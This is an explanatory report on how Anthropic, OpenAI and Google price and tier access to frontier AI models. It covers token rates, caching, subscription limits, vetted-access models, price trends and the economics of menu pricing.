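# How the pricing and subsidy of frontier AI models shape who uses them

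## How access to the most capable models is sold

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write and edit text, produce software, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Three American companies make the best-known ones: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models and the ChatGPT application) and Google (Gemini). Customers send requests over the internet to a model running in a data centre, and almost never receive a copy of it. The companies charge either by the amount of text or through a monthly fee. These charges, and the limits that come with them, affect who uses the best systems, how much, and for what.

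### Tokens and the four items on a bill

Sellers measure use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. The list price is the published rate per million tokens before discounts, and it varies with how the tokens are used.

Fresh input is text the model processes from scratch, such as a question, instructions or an attached document. Output is what the model produces, including any reasoning it writes out before it answers, and it costs about five times as much as input at all three companies. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, for example, lists a single output rate for "response and reasoning". The other two items are cache writes and cache reads. A model keeps nothing between requests, so a program working through a long task has to resend the whole history at every step. To avoid processing the same text each time, the seller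 can store it in processed form (a cache write) and reuse it later (a cache read).

The cost of using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, can depend heavily on caching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fresh input at $10 per million tokens, cache writes at $12.50, cache reads at $1 and output at $50. Suppose a coding assistant makes twenty requests about the same 100,000 tokens of code, each with 2,000 tokens of output. If it sends the code fresh every time, the input costs $20. With a cache, the input costs $1.25 for the first request and 10 cents for each of the other nineteen, or $3.15 in total. The output adds $2 either way, so the job costs $22 or $5.15, depending on whether the software around the model uses the cache.

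The price of a request also depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation the model spends on it. OpenAI charges the same rate per token at every level, but higher effort tends to use more tokens, so two customers can ask the same model the same question and pay quite different amounts. When a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges double for input and 50 percent more for output. All three companies add 10 percent when a customer wants the processing done in a particular region.

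### Why another user is never almost free

Once a company has written a word processor, each extra copy costs it almost nothing, so free trials cost it little beyond any lost sales. An AI model has to do new computation for every request, on specialised chips that are expensive to buy and power and can serve only a limited number of people at once. The cost of computing the answer to one more request is called the marginal serving cost. It may be only a fraction of a cent for a short question, but the company pays it for every question a user asks.

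A user might send fifty requests a day, each with 10,000 tokens of input (as in a long conversation) and 1,000 of output. By a rough calculation, thirty days of this use without caching would come to $180 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model on general sale. The same use of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, would come to $4.80. The sellers' own costs may be much lower than list prices, but the price gap between the models explains much of what each company is willing to give away.

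Free ChatGPT accounts can use only Luna, the smallest model of its family, as Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported. In August 2026 OpenAI removed the cap on text chats for these accounts, but separate limits remain on images and file uploads. The computation still has to be paid for, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* presented advertising as a way to keep free and cheap plans available. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* now warns that free users in some countries may see ads.

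Unlike a word processor, GPT-6 Astra is priced partly by speed, which is another sign that hardware is scarce. OpenAI charges half the standard rate if the customer accepts a delay, and double for fast responses.

### Three ways to buy

The most direct way to buy access is through the API, which connects a customer's own software to a model. The customer pays by the token, with no monthly fee. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and 20 cents per million tokens for cache reads. The previous version cost $10 for input and $50 for output. OpenAI charges $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest top model, on its rate card for large companies that pay by the token. The API has a separate price list, but the older GPT-6 Astra costs the same on both, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably does too. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs $4 and $20. Until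 November 30 it cost half that, because Google Cloud was returning half of customers' spending as credits.

Carbon costs half as much per token as its rivals, but not necessarily half as much per finished task, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Prices differ far more within one company. GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents and 50 cents, costs one-eightieth as much as GPT-6.2 Astra.

API customers also face rate limits. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows accounts on its lowest usage tier one million tokens a minute and those on its highest 40 million. It moves customers to higher tiers automatically as they spend more.

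Most individuals instead buy a plan, which charges a fixed monthly fee and limits how much they can use in a set period. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* describes two such limits for ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer office jobs, and Codex, its programming tool. One covers a five-hour window that starts with the subscriber's first message, and the other covers a week. Where both apply, the subscriber must have usage left under each. The number of messages allowed varies because a one-line question uses less than a request to rebuild a program. OpenAI estimates that its $20 Plus plan covers 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna.

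Anthropic states its usage limits as multiples of the Pro plan, with five times as much weekly use on Max and ten times as much on Ultra. Subscribers can use these multiples to compare plans, but not to work out how many tokens each plan includes. A subscriber who runs out can wait or buy prepaid usage credits for use beyond the plan. OpenAI also sells some subscribers an instant reset of their allowance.

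Organisations have a third route, the business contract. The smallest contracts are plans with several seats and a shared bill. Large organisations negotiate their terms. OpenAI's *Pricing*, as it stood in June 2026, listed Enterprise at custom prices with volume discounts. Anthropic gives better terms to customers who buy through its sales staff and commit to a level of spending, and Google has a similar scheme. These buyers use the list price as a starting point for negotiation, and outsiders seldom learn the final price.

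### What each plan included in December 2026

The companies' own pages confirm most of the individual fees. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the three Pro prices, and its *What is ChatGPT Pro?* lists Plus at $20. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*, which predates the Ultra plan, already listed individual plans at $20, $100 and $200. The fees for Go, ChatGPT Business and Google's plans come from *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (Liu, 2026), a comparison by a product manager at the software company Lindy, and were current at the end of September. The fees for Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans come from AI Toolbox's buyer's guide, *Claude Pricing* (2026). The details of which users get which Gemini model come from a Google post of early December, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

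| Plan | Monthly fee | Best model included | Terms for the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, list price $8 input / $40 output** | | | |
| Free | $0 | Sonnet | Not available |
| Pro | $20 | Opus | Usage credits only |
| Max | $100 | Fable 5.2 | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Ultra | $200 | Fable 5.2 | Up to half of a weekly limit twice as large as Max's |
| Team | $25 or $125 a seat ($20 or $100 billed annually) | Opus on standard seats, Fable 5.2 on premium seats | Usage credits on standard seats; up to half of the weekly limit on premium seats |
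| Enterprise | From $20 a seat, plus usage | Fable 5.2 | Standard API rates |
| **OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, list price $8 input / $40 output (Enterprise rate card)** | | | |
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna in chat, GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | Not available |
| Go | $8 | As Free, with higher limits on tools | Not available |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Astra, in Work and Codex only | Roughly 5–45 messages in five hours |
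| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Astra, in ordinary chat as well | Larger allowances; no five-hour limit in Work and Codex |
| Business | $25 a user ($20 billed annually) | GPT-6 Astra | In chat, 15 messages a month on a standard seat and 50 a week on a premium seat; separate allowance in Work and Codex |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | GPT-6.2 Astra, in Work and Codex | Token rates, on contracts that bill by the token |
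| **Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, list price $4 input / $20 output** | | | |
| Free | $0 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Not available |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Not available |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | Not available |
| AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Included, within the plan's limits |

OpenAI's subscriber guides still list allowances for GPT-6 Astra, the September version, while a separate article covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Google also offers Carbon to organisations through Gemini for Business.

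A $20 monthly subscription buys access to different models at each company. OpenAI's Plus plan includes limited use of Astra, but only in Work and Codex, according to the company's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Using Astra in ordinary chat, where it is called GPT-6 Pro, requires a more expensive plan. Google's $20 plan includes its second-best model. Anthropic's Pro plan includes Opus, but subscribers who want Fable pay for every token on top of the fee. Flat-fee access to the top model starts at $20 a month at OpenAI and about $100 at the other two. Reserving the best model for more expensive plans saves computation and gives heavy users a reason to pay more.

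Even on Max and Ultra, Fable draws on the same weekly allowance as the other models and uses it up faster, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Subscribers who have used half the allowance must switch to another model or buy credits. These terms are recent, since a promotion gave cheaper plans access to Fable 5 until July 19, 2026.

Subscription plans have also begun to include API credits. Anthropic's plan table lists monthly credits of $100 for Max subscribers and $200 for Ultra subscribers, the same amounts as the subscription fees.

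Paying more does not always mean getting a model sooner. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, GPT-6 Astra was off by default for Enterprise customers at launch, until the workspace owner turned it on. An employee of a large firm could therefore be without a model that a freelancer had for $20 a month. Anthropic also left Fable 5.2 off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. After seven days, however, it added the model for staff who already had an earlier Fable, unless the administrator had opted out.

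### Three meanings of "the most capable system"

The phrase usually refers to a company's flagship, the most capable model it sells to the general public. In December 2026 the flagships were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. List prices, plan fees and usage limits apply to flagships, and most claims about how many people use the best AI are also about them.

Customers who pay for a flagship model do not always get its answers. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2 as a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, most Claude applications send it to an older, weaker Opus model.

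Some customers can get around this with a vetted-access model, which a company sells only to buyers it has approved. Anthropic's is Claude Mythos 5.2, for which security teams apply through a verification programme. Its advantage over Fable on ordinary work looks small. Anthropic reports 75.3 percent for Mythos and 74.6 percent for Fable on one test of scientific research. Mythos is meant for the work that Fable's safeguards block. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers at $20 and $100 per million tokens, double the rate of GPT-6 Astra, while Google's "Cyber Permissive" version of Carbon costs the same as the standard one. Unapproved buyers cannot get these models at any price. Required approval does not always mean a model is dangerous, since OpenAI also requires it for a version of Astra set up for lawyers. Claims about whether screening keeps dangerous abilities away from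 the wrong people are about vetted-access models.

The third meaning is the unreleased model that a company's own staff use. It has no list price, and no plan includes it. Claims that developers are ahead of their customers are about models of this kind.

One model can pass through all three positions. OpenAI's launch material for businesses, *GPT‑6 Astra*, says that the company's staff had the model weeks before the public did, and that its engineers used it to find the fault behind slow sessions in Codex. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model went on September 3 to customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, and that a selected group was due to follow before general release. The wider launch ran late, and OpenAI gave its paying subscribers extra allowance to make up for it. By the middle of the month, anyone with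 $20 could use the model. Some models kept inside the companies may never be released to the public.

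## Three meanings of the price of a model

Claims that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive usually start from list prices, because companies publish them and anyone can compare them. But "the price of a model" can also mean either of two other quantities, and one of the three can rise while another falls.

The cost of a finished task is what a customer pays to get one job done, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by its rate and adding the results. The price of a fixed level of capability is the least anyone has to pay for work that meets a given standard, such as GPT-4's score in 2023 on some set of tests. This price falls as sellers release models that meet the same standard for less.

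Suppose a company's flagship model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 100,000 of them on a typical programming task, so the task costs $1. A year later, a new flagship has the same list price but reasons for longer and uses 300,000 tokens, so the task costs $3. By then, a small model priced at 50 cents per million tokens is as good as the old flagship and also uses 100,000 tokens, so anyone content with last year's standard can pay 5 cents. The flagship's list price has stayed the same, the cost of a task on it has tripled, and the price of last year's capability has fallen by 95 percent.

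### Flagship list prices since 2023

The table below gives prices for OpenAI's top general models from GPT-4 onwards and Anthropic's top models of 2026. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the source for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) is the source for the models in between, and it gives only their input prices. The price of GPT-5.5 comes from a comparison in nextgengadgetsai's *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026).

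| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
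| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (approved customers only) | April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

OpenAI's input price fell by 94 percent between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then rose almost sixfold with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra costs about a quarter of GPT-4's original price for input and two thirds of its original price for output. *ReGE* (2026), a paper on AI agents, lists GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model of the family before GPT-6, at $4 for input and $20 for output in October 2026. A customer who moved from Sol to GPT-6 Astra paid two and a half times as much per token.

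The trend in this series depends on which models it includes. In late 2024 OpenAI also sold o1, an early reasoning model, at $15 per million input tokens, three times GPT-4o's launch price. Its more powerful version, o1-pro, cost $150. Counting these models as the flagships would replace the table's steady decline with a tall peak.

Du looked for a trend across 62 dated prices by sorting models into price tiers and fitting a curve to each. Among models below 50 cents per million input tokens, prices halved about every 13 months. Among those above $5, time explained only 3 percent of the variation. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model whose price fell below $5 dropped out of the top tier, so that tier could hardly have shown a collapse in prices. Even in the cheapest tier, the curve explained only 19 percent of the variation. The dated prices support only the more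 modest conclusion that the price of the best model has gone up as well as down.

The price of Anthropic's Mythos class fell faster in 2026 than any other at the top of the market. In April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company offered Claude Mythos Preview at $25 and $125, but only to participants in the security programme of that name. In June it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of a single underlying model, at $10 and $50. Anthropic told existing customers that Mythos 5 would be comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so the list price and the price of a roughly fixed capability both fell by 60 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a starting price of $8 and $40, 68 percent below the April price. The April price probably overstates what the early customers spent, because Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million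 in usage credits for them.

The price of the best Claude model available to the public doubled in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 above Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers had never been able to buy Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 scored 5.7 percent higher than Opus 4.8 on one collection of tests, which cost $9,940 to run on Fable 5 and $4,970 on Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not raise the price of Opus itself. Its *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists five successive versions, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, at the same $5 and $25.

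### How a change in one rate reaches the bill

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, it kept the $10 input and $50 output rates but cut the price of cache reads by 75 percent, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Rereading a million tokens of stored text now cost 25 cents instead of $1. That was a fortieth of the price of fresh input, compared with a tenth on earlier Claude models. Cache reads were therefore cheaper on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5, which charged 50 cents, although fresh input and output cost twice as much on Fable.

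The cut matters most for long agent sessions. A model that rereads 100,000 tokens of history at each of fifty steps reads 5 million tokens from the cache. If it also processes 200,000 tokens of fresh input and produces 100,000 tokens of output, the bill, excluding cache writes, is as follows.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 with 1.7 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million cache reads | $5.00 | $1.25 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
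| 0.2 million fresh input | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.60 | $2.00 |
| 0.1 million output (0.17 million in the last column) | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $8.50 |
| **Total** | **$12.00** | **$8.25** | **$6.60** | **$11.75** |

With the same number of tokens, the session costs 31 percent less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. That is consistent with Anthropic's forecast, reported by TechSpot, of savings of about 25 percent on typical work and up to 45 percent on work that relies heavily on agents.

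The last column is needed because the two models use different numbers of tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares AI models, ran both on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests of reasoning, knowledge, programming and office work. At the highest effort setting, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. The average cost of a task rose by 20 percent, from $3.14 to $3.76, and would have been about $5.16 without the cheaper cache reads.

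In the example, the extra output offsets nearly all the saving on cache reads, so the bill falls by only 25 cents. With 1 million cache reads instead of 5 million, the bill rises from $8.00 on Fable 5 to $10.75 on Fable 5.1. Each million cache reads saves 75 cents, but each million output tokens on Fable 5 becomes 1.7 million on Fable 5.1, which adds $35. Fable 5.1 is therefore cheaper only if the session has more than about 47 cache reads for every output token on Fable 5. Long agent sessions can exceed that ratio, but a short exchange containing a hard question will not.

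Customers can avoid much of the increase by choosing a lower effort setting. One step below the maximum, Fable 5.1 scored 65 on the index at $2.72 per task, while Fable 5 at its maximum scored 62 at $3.14. Across Fable 5.1's five settings, output tokens varied elevenfold and the score ranged from 58 to 66. A cost per task is also hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* later listed the same model at $10.85 per task with a score of 50, apparently after a change to the index.

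Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, described Fable 5.2 as a 20 percent cost reduction. The prices of input, output and cache reads all fell by 20 percent, which lowers the cost of the example from $8.25 to $6.60. A customer's bill falls by 20 percent only if the new model uses as many tokens as the old one.

### When the lower list price leads to the higher bill

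The same problem affects any comparison between companies. To measure how often list prices mislead buyers, Chen and colleagues ran eight reasoning models on twelve tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and agent tasks, and compared the total cost of every pair of models on each task. In 32 percent of these comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80 percent below GPT-5.4's but cost 38 percent more across all the tasks.

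A model with a fifth of the price per token costs more to use once it needs more than five times as many tokens, and gaps of that size are common. An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, gives the example of a probability problem that both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 solved. GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 output tokens at $14 per million, which cost about 1.4 cents. Gemini produced 12,335 at $3 per million, which cost about 3.7 cents. The written solutions were almost equally long, and the difference came from the reasoning before them. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, 70 percent of the reversals in the March version disappeared.

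*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) breaks down the cost of running reasoning models on standard tests. In the median run, reasoning accounted for 94.7 percent of the spending on generated tokens, so customers pay the output rate mostly for text that is not part of the answer. The amount is also hard to predict, since Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same question could differ by a factor of 9.7 in reasoning tokens.

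The study's headline figure, a reversal of up to 28 times, is less informative than the 32 percent. In the March version, it came from comparing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that seems to have answered without extended reasoning. The study's example among models that all reasoned at length was a reversal of 6.2 times. List prices still ranked the models correctly in about two thirds of cases. A model with a much lower list price can cost less to run even if it uses many more tokens. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much per attempt.

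A bill also leaves out whether the work was any good. Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A model that charges 50 cents and succeeds half the time then costs $1 per success. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, applied a measure of this kind to thirty problems from a 2026 mathematics competition:

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
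|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (default effort) | 137 of 150 | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents |

Fable 5's list price was five times Sonnet 5's, but a correct answer cost only 2.8 times as much. Terra and Sonnet 5 had similar list prices in the autumn ($2 and $12 for Terra, $2 and $10 for Sonnet), but in Moon's July test a correct answer from Terra had cost a third as much as one from Sonnet. The test had too few problems to rank the models by accuracy, though the differences in cost are large.

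Cost per correct answer is a suitable measure only if the customer can recognise a wrong answer and a wrong answer does no damage. For customers who need a dependable model, *Claw-Eval* offers a stricter measure, the cost of getting a task right three times out of three. That cost was $2.69 with GPT-5.4 and $0.58 with GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model that was nearly as reliable.

The software around a model can affect the cost of a task as much as the choice of model does, even when list prices stay the same. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, tested several ways of managing what the model reads. With GPT-5.5, compaction, in which the software condenses earlier work to save space, raised the average cost of a task from 34 cents to $2.67 because the model kept rechecking results it had already obtained. Giving the model a guide to what the data mean halved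 the cost of a task on Gemini.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

In the summer of 2026, the three kinds of price diverged within Anthropic's range. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had the same input and output rates, but the average task cost 20 percent more on Fable 5.1 at full effort. By September, Anthropic was also selling Opus 5 at $2.34 per task. Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Fable 5, so customers who were satisfied with what Fable 5 could do in June could get it for 25 percent less three months later.

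Prices have fallen far more over longer periods. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied business use of models through two marketplaces. OpenRouter gives software developers one connection to hundreds of models from many sellers, and its public pages provided prices from July 2023 and daily use from January 2025. Microsoft's Azure cloud provided usage records for individual firms up to June 2025. The economists grouped models with similar capability scores on the Artificial Analysis index and tracked the lowest input price in each group. For models in GPT-4's class, that price fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, which would reduce GPT-4's $30 per million tokens to about 3 cents.

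The figure is based on the cheapest model in each group, whether or not many people use it, and on the assumption that models with similar test scores are equally good. It also covers only the price of input. A cheap model that reasons at length may produce many more tokens than GPT-4 did, so the cost of a finished task may have fallen by less than the price per token. Du gives a more cautious example. In February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents per million input tokens and beat GPT-4 on most tests, a 300-fold fall in price in just under two years.

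The cost of completed work has also fallen. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest cost of a successful result on simulated airline and shop customer service fell exponentially as new models came out. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a 2024 test of 690 office tasks, such as sending emails. The best agent in 2024 completed 43 percent of them. In 2026 DeepSeek-V4-pro completed 84.2 percent at an average cost of 1.7 cents a task, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent. DeepSeek's model also made a harmful mistake, such as emailing the wrong person, in 12.8 percent of tasks, which an employer might well pay more to avoid.

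Demirer and colleagues found that customers were not paying much less per token, even though capability had become much cheaper. Throughout 2025 the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 for output. The models that customers used improved over the same months, with the index score behind the median token rising from 0.30 to 0.44. So customers seem to have used falling prices mainly to buy better models rather than to buy the old ones for less, which is also how Demirer and colleagues interpret the figures.

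The average price leaves out discounts for cached text, which OpenRouter's data did not record, so the price customers actually paid may have fallen. The result also may not extend to other groups of customers, because OpenRouter's are mostly developers and young companies, and programming made up nearly half of recent use. The data end before the flagship price rises of 2026. A steady average price also doesn't mean that most customers were using flagships, since even in programming, the most demanding kind of use, the average model was well short of the best available.

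Competition explains part of the gap between the cheapest price and the price people pay. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, and at least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely available ones. At the same test score, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether this is because customers distrust open-weight models, value support and privacy, or find that the tests miss differences in quality.

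Sellers of closed models seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were available, and their successors often cost about the same. Customers therefore benefit from the falling price of capability mainly by switching to a newer or smaller model.

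## Why sellers offer several plans and versions

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra in plans that cost $20, $100, $200 and $500 a month, and also by the token. It offers so many prices partly because customers value the same model very differently. A programmer who works with it all day might pay hundreds of dollars a month, while a student who wants help with an occasional essay might stop at $20. If OpenAI charged everyone $20, it would forgo most of what the programmer would have paid, and if it charged everyone $250, it would lose the student. It cannot charge each customer the most they would pay, because it does not know that amount and customers have no reason to reveal it.

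Sometimes a seller can tell which group a customer belongs to. Anthropic gives nonprofits a discount on its Team and Enterprise plans, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), approved life-science laboratories at US universities can get up to 30 ChatGPT Business seats free for up to a year. For everyone else, the seller has to design a menu of plans so that customers sort themselves by the plan they choose. Economists call this screening, or price discrimination by menu. When the plans offer different qualities of one product, they also call it versioning.

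A menu of plans works only if customers find the plan meant for them worth its price and do not prefer one meant for someone else. The seller risks heavy users settling for the cheap plan, so the better the seller makes that plan, the less it can charge for the expensive one.

### A light user and a heavy user

Suppose a company has two potential customers, a light user and a heavy user. The light user would pay $20 for a small plan that costs the company $5 to provide. The heavy user would pay $250 for a large plan that costs $60 to provide. If the company could tell them apart, it could charge each the full amount and earn $15 plus $190, or $205. Since it cannot, it has to consider what the small plan is worth to the heavy user.

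If the small plan includes the flagship model, it is worth $60 to the heavy user. They would gain $40 by buying it for $20, so the large plan has to offer them at least the same gain. Since the large plan is worth $250 to them, it can cost at most $210. The company then makes a profit of $150 from the heavy user and $15 from the light one. It would make more by dropping the light user and charging the heavy user $250.

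Now suppose the company removes the flagship from the small plan. The light user does not mind and still pays $20, but the heavy user now values the small plan at only $30. Buying it would leave the heavy user $10 better off, so the company can charge $240 for the large plan.

| What the company sells | Small plan | Large plan | Profit | Heavy user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plans, each with the flagship | $20 | $210 | $165 | $40 |
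| Large plan only | – | $250 | $190 | $0 |
| Both plans, flagship in the large one only | $20 | $240 | $195 | $10 |

The small plan costs $5 to serve with or without the flagship, so withholding the flagship saves no computation. The extra $30 comes entirely from the heavy user. Withholding the best model from cheap plans can therefore raise profit even when including it would cost nothing extra. It also lets the company serve the light user, whom it would otherwise have turned away.

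The result depends on how many light users there are and how much they value the flagship. If light users would pay only $17 for a small plan without the flagship, leaving it out loses the company $3 on each light user and gains $27 on each heavy user, because the large plan can now cost $237 instead of $210. With more than nine light users for every heavy user, the company earns more by putting the flagship in both plans.

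### From two users to a full menu

Customers have many tasks, and each task is worth a different amount to each customer. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) worked out what a single profit-maximising seller should offer such customers.

In their model, a user can get better results on a task by using more input tokens, which give the AI more context, or more output tokens, which let it reason for longer. The user can also improve results on every task at once by fine-tuning the AI, or training it further on the user's own data. All three have diminishing returns. In the main example, the quality of the work on one task is xᵅyᵝ(b + z)ᵞ, where x, y and z are the numbers of input, output and fine-tuning tokens and b is the AI's quality before fine-tuning. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling all three token counts less than doubles the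 quality.

The seller sees how many tokens a user buys but not what they are for. The user divides them among tasks to get the most value, putting more into the tasks that matter more. If α and β are both ¼, as in the paper's numerical example, a task worth twice as much gets four times as many tokens. Bergemann and colleagues showed that when a user divides tokens this way, the benefit of any package equals a single number, θ, multiplied by the quality the whole package would produce on one task. θ is therefore all the seller needs to know about that user's demand.

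When all of a user's tasks are equally valuable, θ in this example is the value of a task multiplied by the square root of the number of tasks. A lawyer with 100 tasks has the same θ as a shopkeeper with 400 tasks that are each half as valuable, because the square root of 400 is twice the square root of 100. Both would choose the same plan from any menu, so the seller does not need to know which one is the lawyer.

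As in the two-user example, improving a plan for lighter users makes it more attractive to everyone with a higher θ, so the seller has to lower the heavier users' prices to keep them on their own plans. The seller therefore values a user's demand at less than θ. This lower figure, the virtual value, is θ − (1 − F)/f, where F is the share of users with lower demand and f is the density of users at that point. The seller adds tokens to a plan until the cost of a little more quality equals the virtual value. The heaviest users get the efficient amount, which maximises value minus cost, and everyone else gets less. Users whose virtual value is zero or below get nothing.

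In the numerical example, values and numbers of tasks are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the virtual value is (3θ − 1)/2. The seller turns away everyone with a θ below one third, or 56 percent of potential users, even though a few tokens would be worth more to each of them than the tokens cost. This percentage rests on convenient assumptions and isn't an estimate of the real market, but it shows how many people a seller with market power might leave out if it cared only about profit.

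A seller can implement the optimal menu as a set of two-part tariffs, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. Lighter users choose a low fee and a high price per token, and heavier users choose the reverse. In the example, a user with a θ of one half pays a per-token price of twice the processing cost, while the heaviest user's per-token price equals the cost. Including the fee, the lighter user pays 3.3 times the cost and the heaviest pays 1.12 times. The heaviest user buys 94 times as many tokens as the lighter user and pays 32 times as much. The paper's abstract refers to "higher markups for more intensive users", but in the derivation heavier users face a lower markup on each token and a higher upfront fee.

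A revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), describes the menu as a set of committed-spend contracts. The buyer pays for a budget and spends it on tokens priced at marginal cost, so the seller profits from the budget, not the tokens. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin described the forms this can take. In a maximum-spend plan, the user buys credits and spends them until they run out. In a minimum-spend plan, the user commits to a minimum monthly spend in return for a lower price per token. The seller can also use a two-part tariff.

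AI companies sell plans like all of these. A subscription with a weekly allowance resembles a maximum-spend plan. Anthropic gives better terms to Enterprise customers who commit to a level of spending, which amounts to a minimum-spend plan. It also charges a fee per Enterprise seat and bills use on top, which is a two-part tariff.

A seller can sometimes earn more by controlling what users do with their tokens as well as how many they get. In an example from *The Economics of Large Language Models*, a seller that can limit only the total number of tokens earns about 10 percent less. OpenAI has some control over use because it gives ChatGPT subscribers one allowance for chat and another for Work and Codex. According to later slides with the same title, the seller loses nothing by limiting only the total if the size of a user's demand doesn't indicate which tasks the user values most.

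### What flat API prices reveal

Unlike these menus, the published API price lists have the same price per token at any volume and no upfront fee. Smolin attributes this to the companies putting growth ahead of profit for now. A flat price equal to a token's marginal cost is efficient because it creates the most total value, but it leaves the seller no profit on each token. Smolin also notes that the price of GPT-4-class capability fell by about 90 percent in its first 16 months on the market.

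This argument is stronger than the evidence supports. It works only if the flat price is close to cost, but a flat price can be far above it. Prices could just as easily have fallen because computation got cheaper or competition increased as because sellers decided to pursue growth. Flagship list prices have also risen since the period Smolin described.

Flat prices may also maximise profit. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models a monopolist whose costs rise in proportion to the number of similar tasks. The most profitable price per task is then the same for large and small buyers. However, the seller in this model fixes how many tokens go to each task, whereas API customers can spend theirs however they like.

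Large buyers often negotiate lower prices, so the flat list prices are probably meant for smaller developers. The discounts that the theory predicts for heavy users are in the private contracts.

### How well the theory fits the plans on sale

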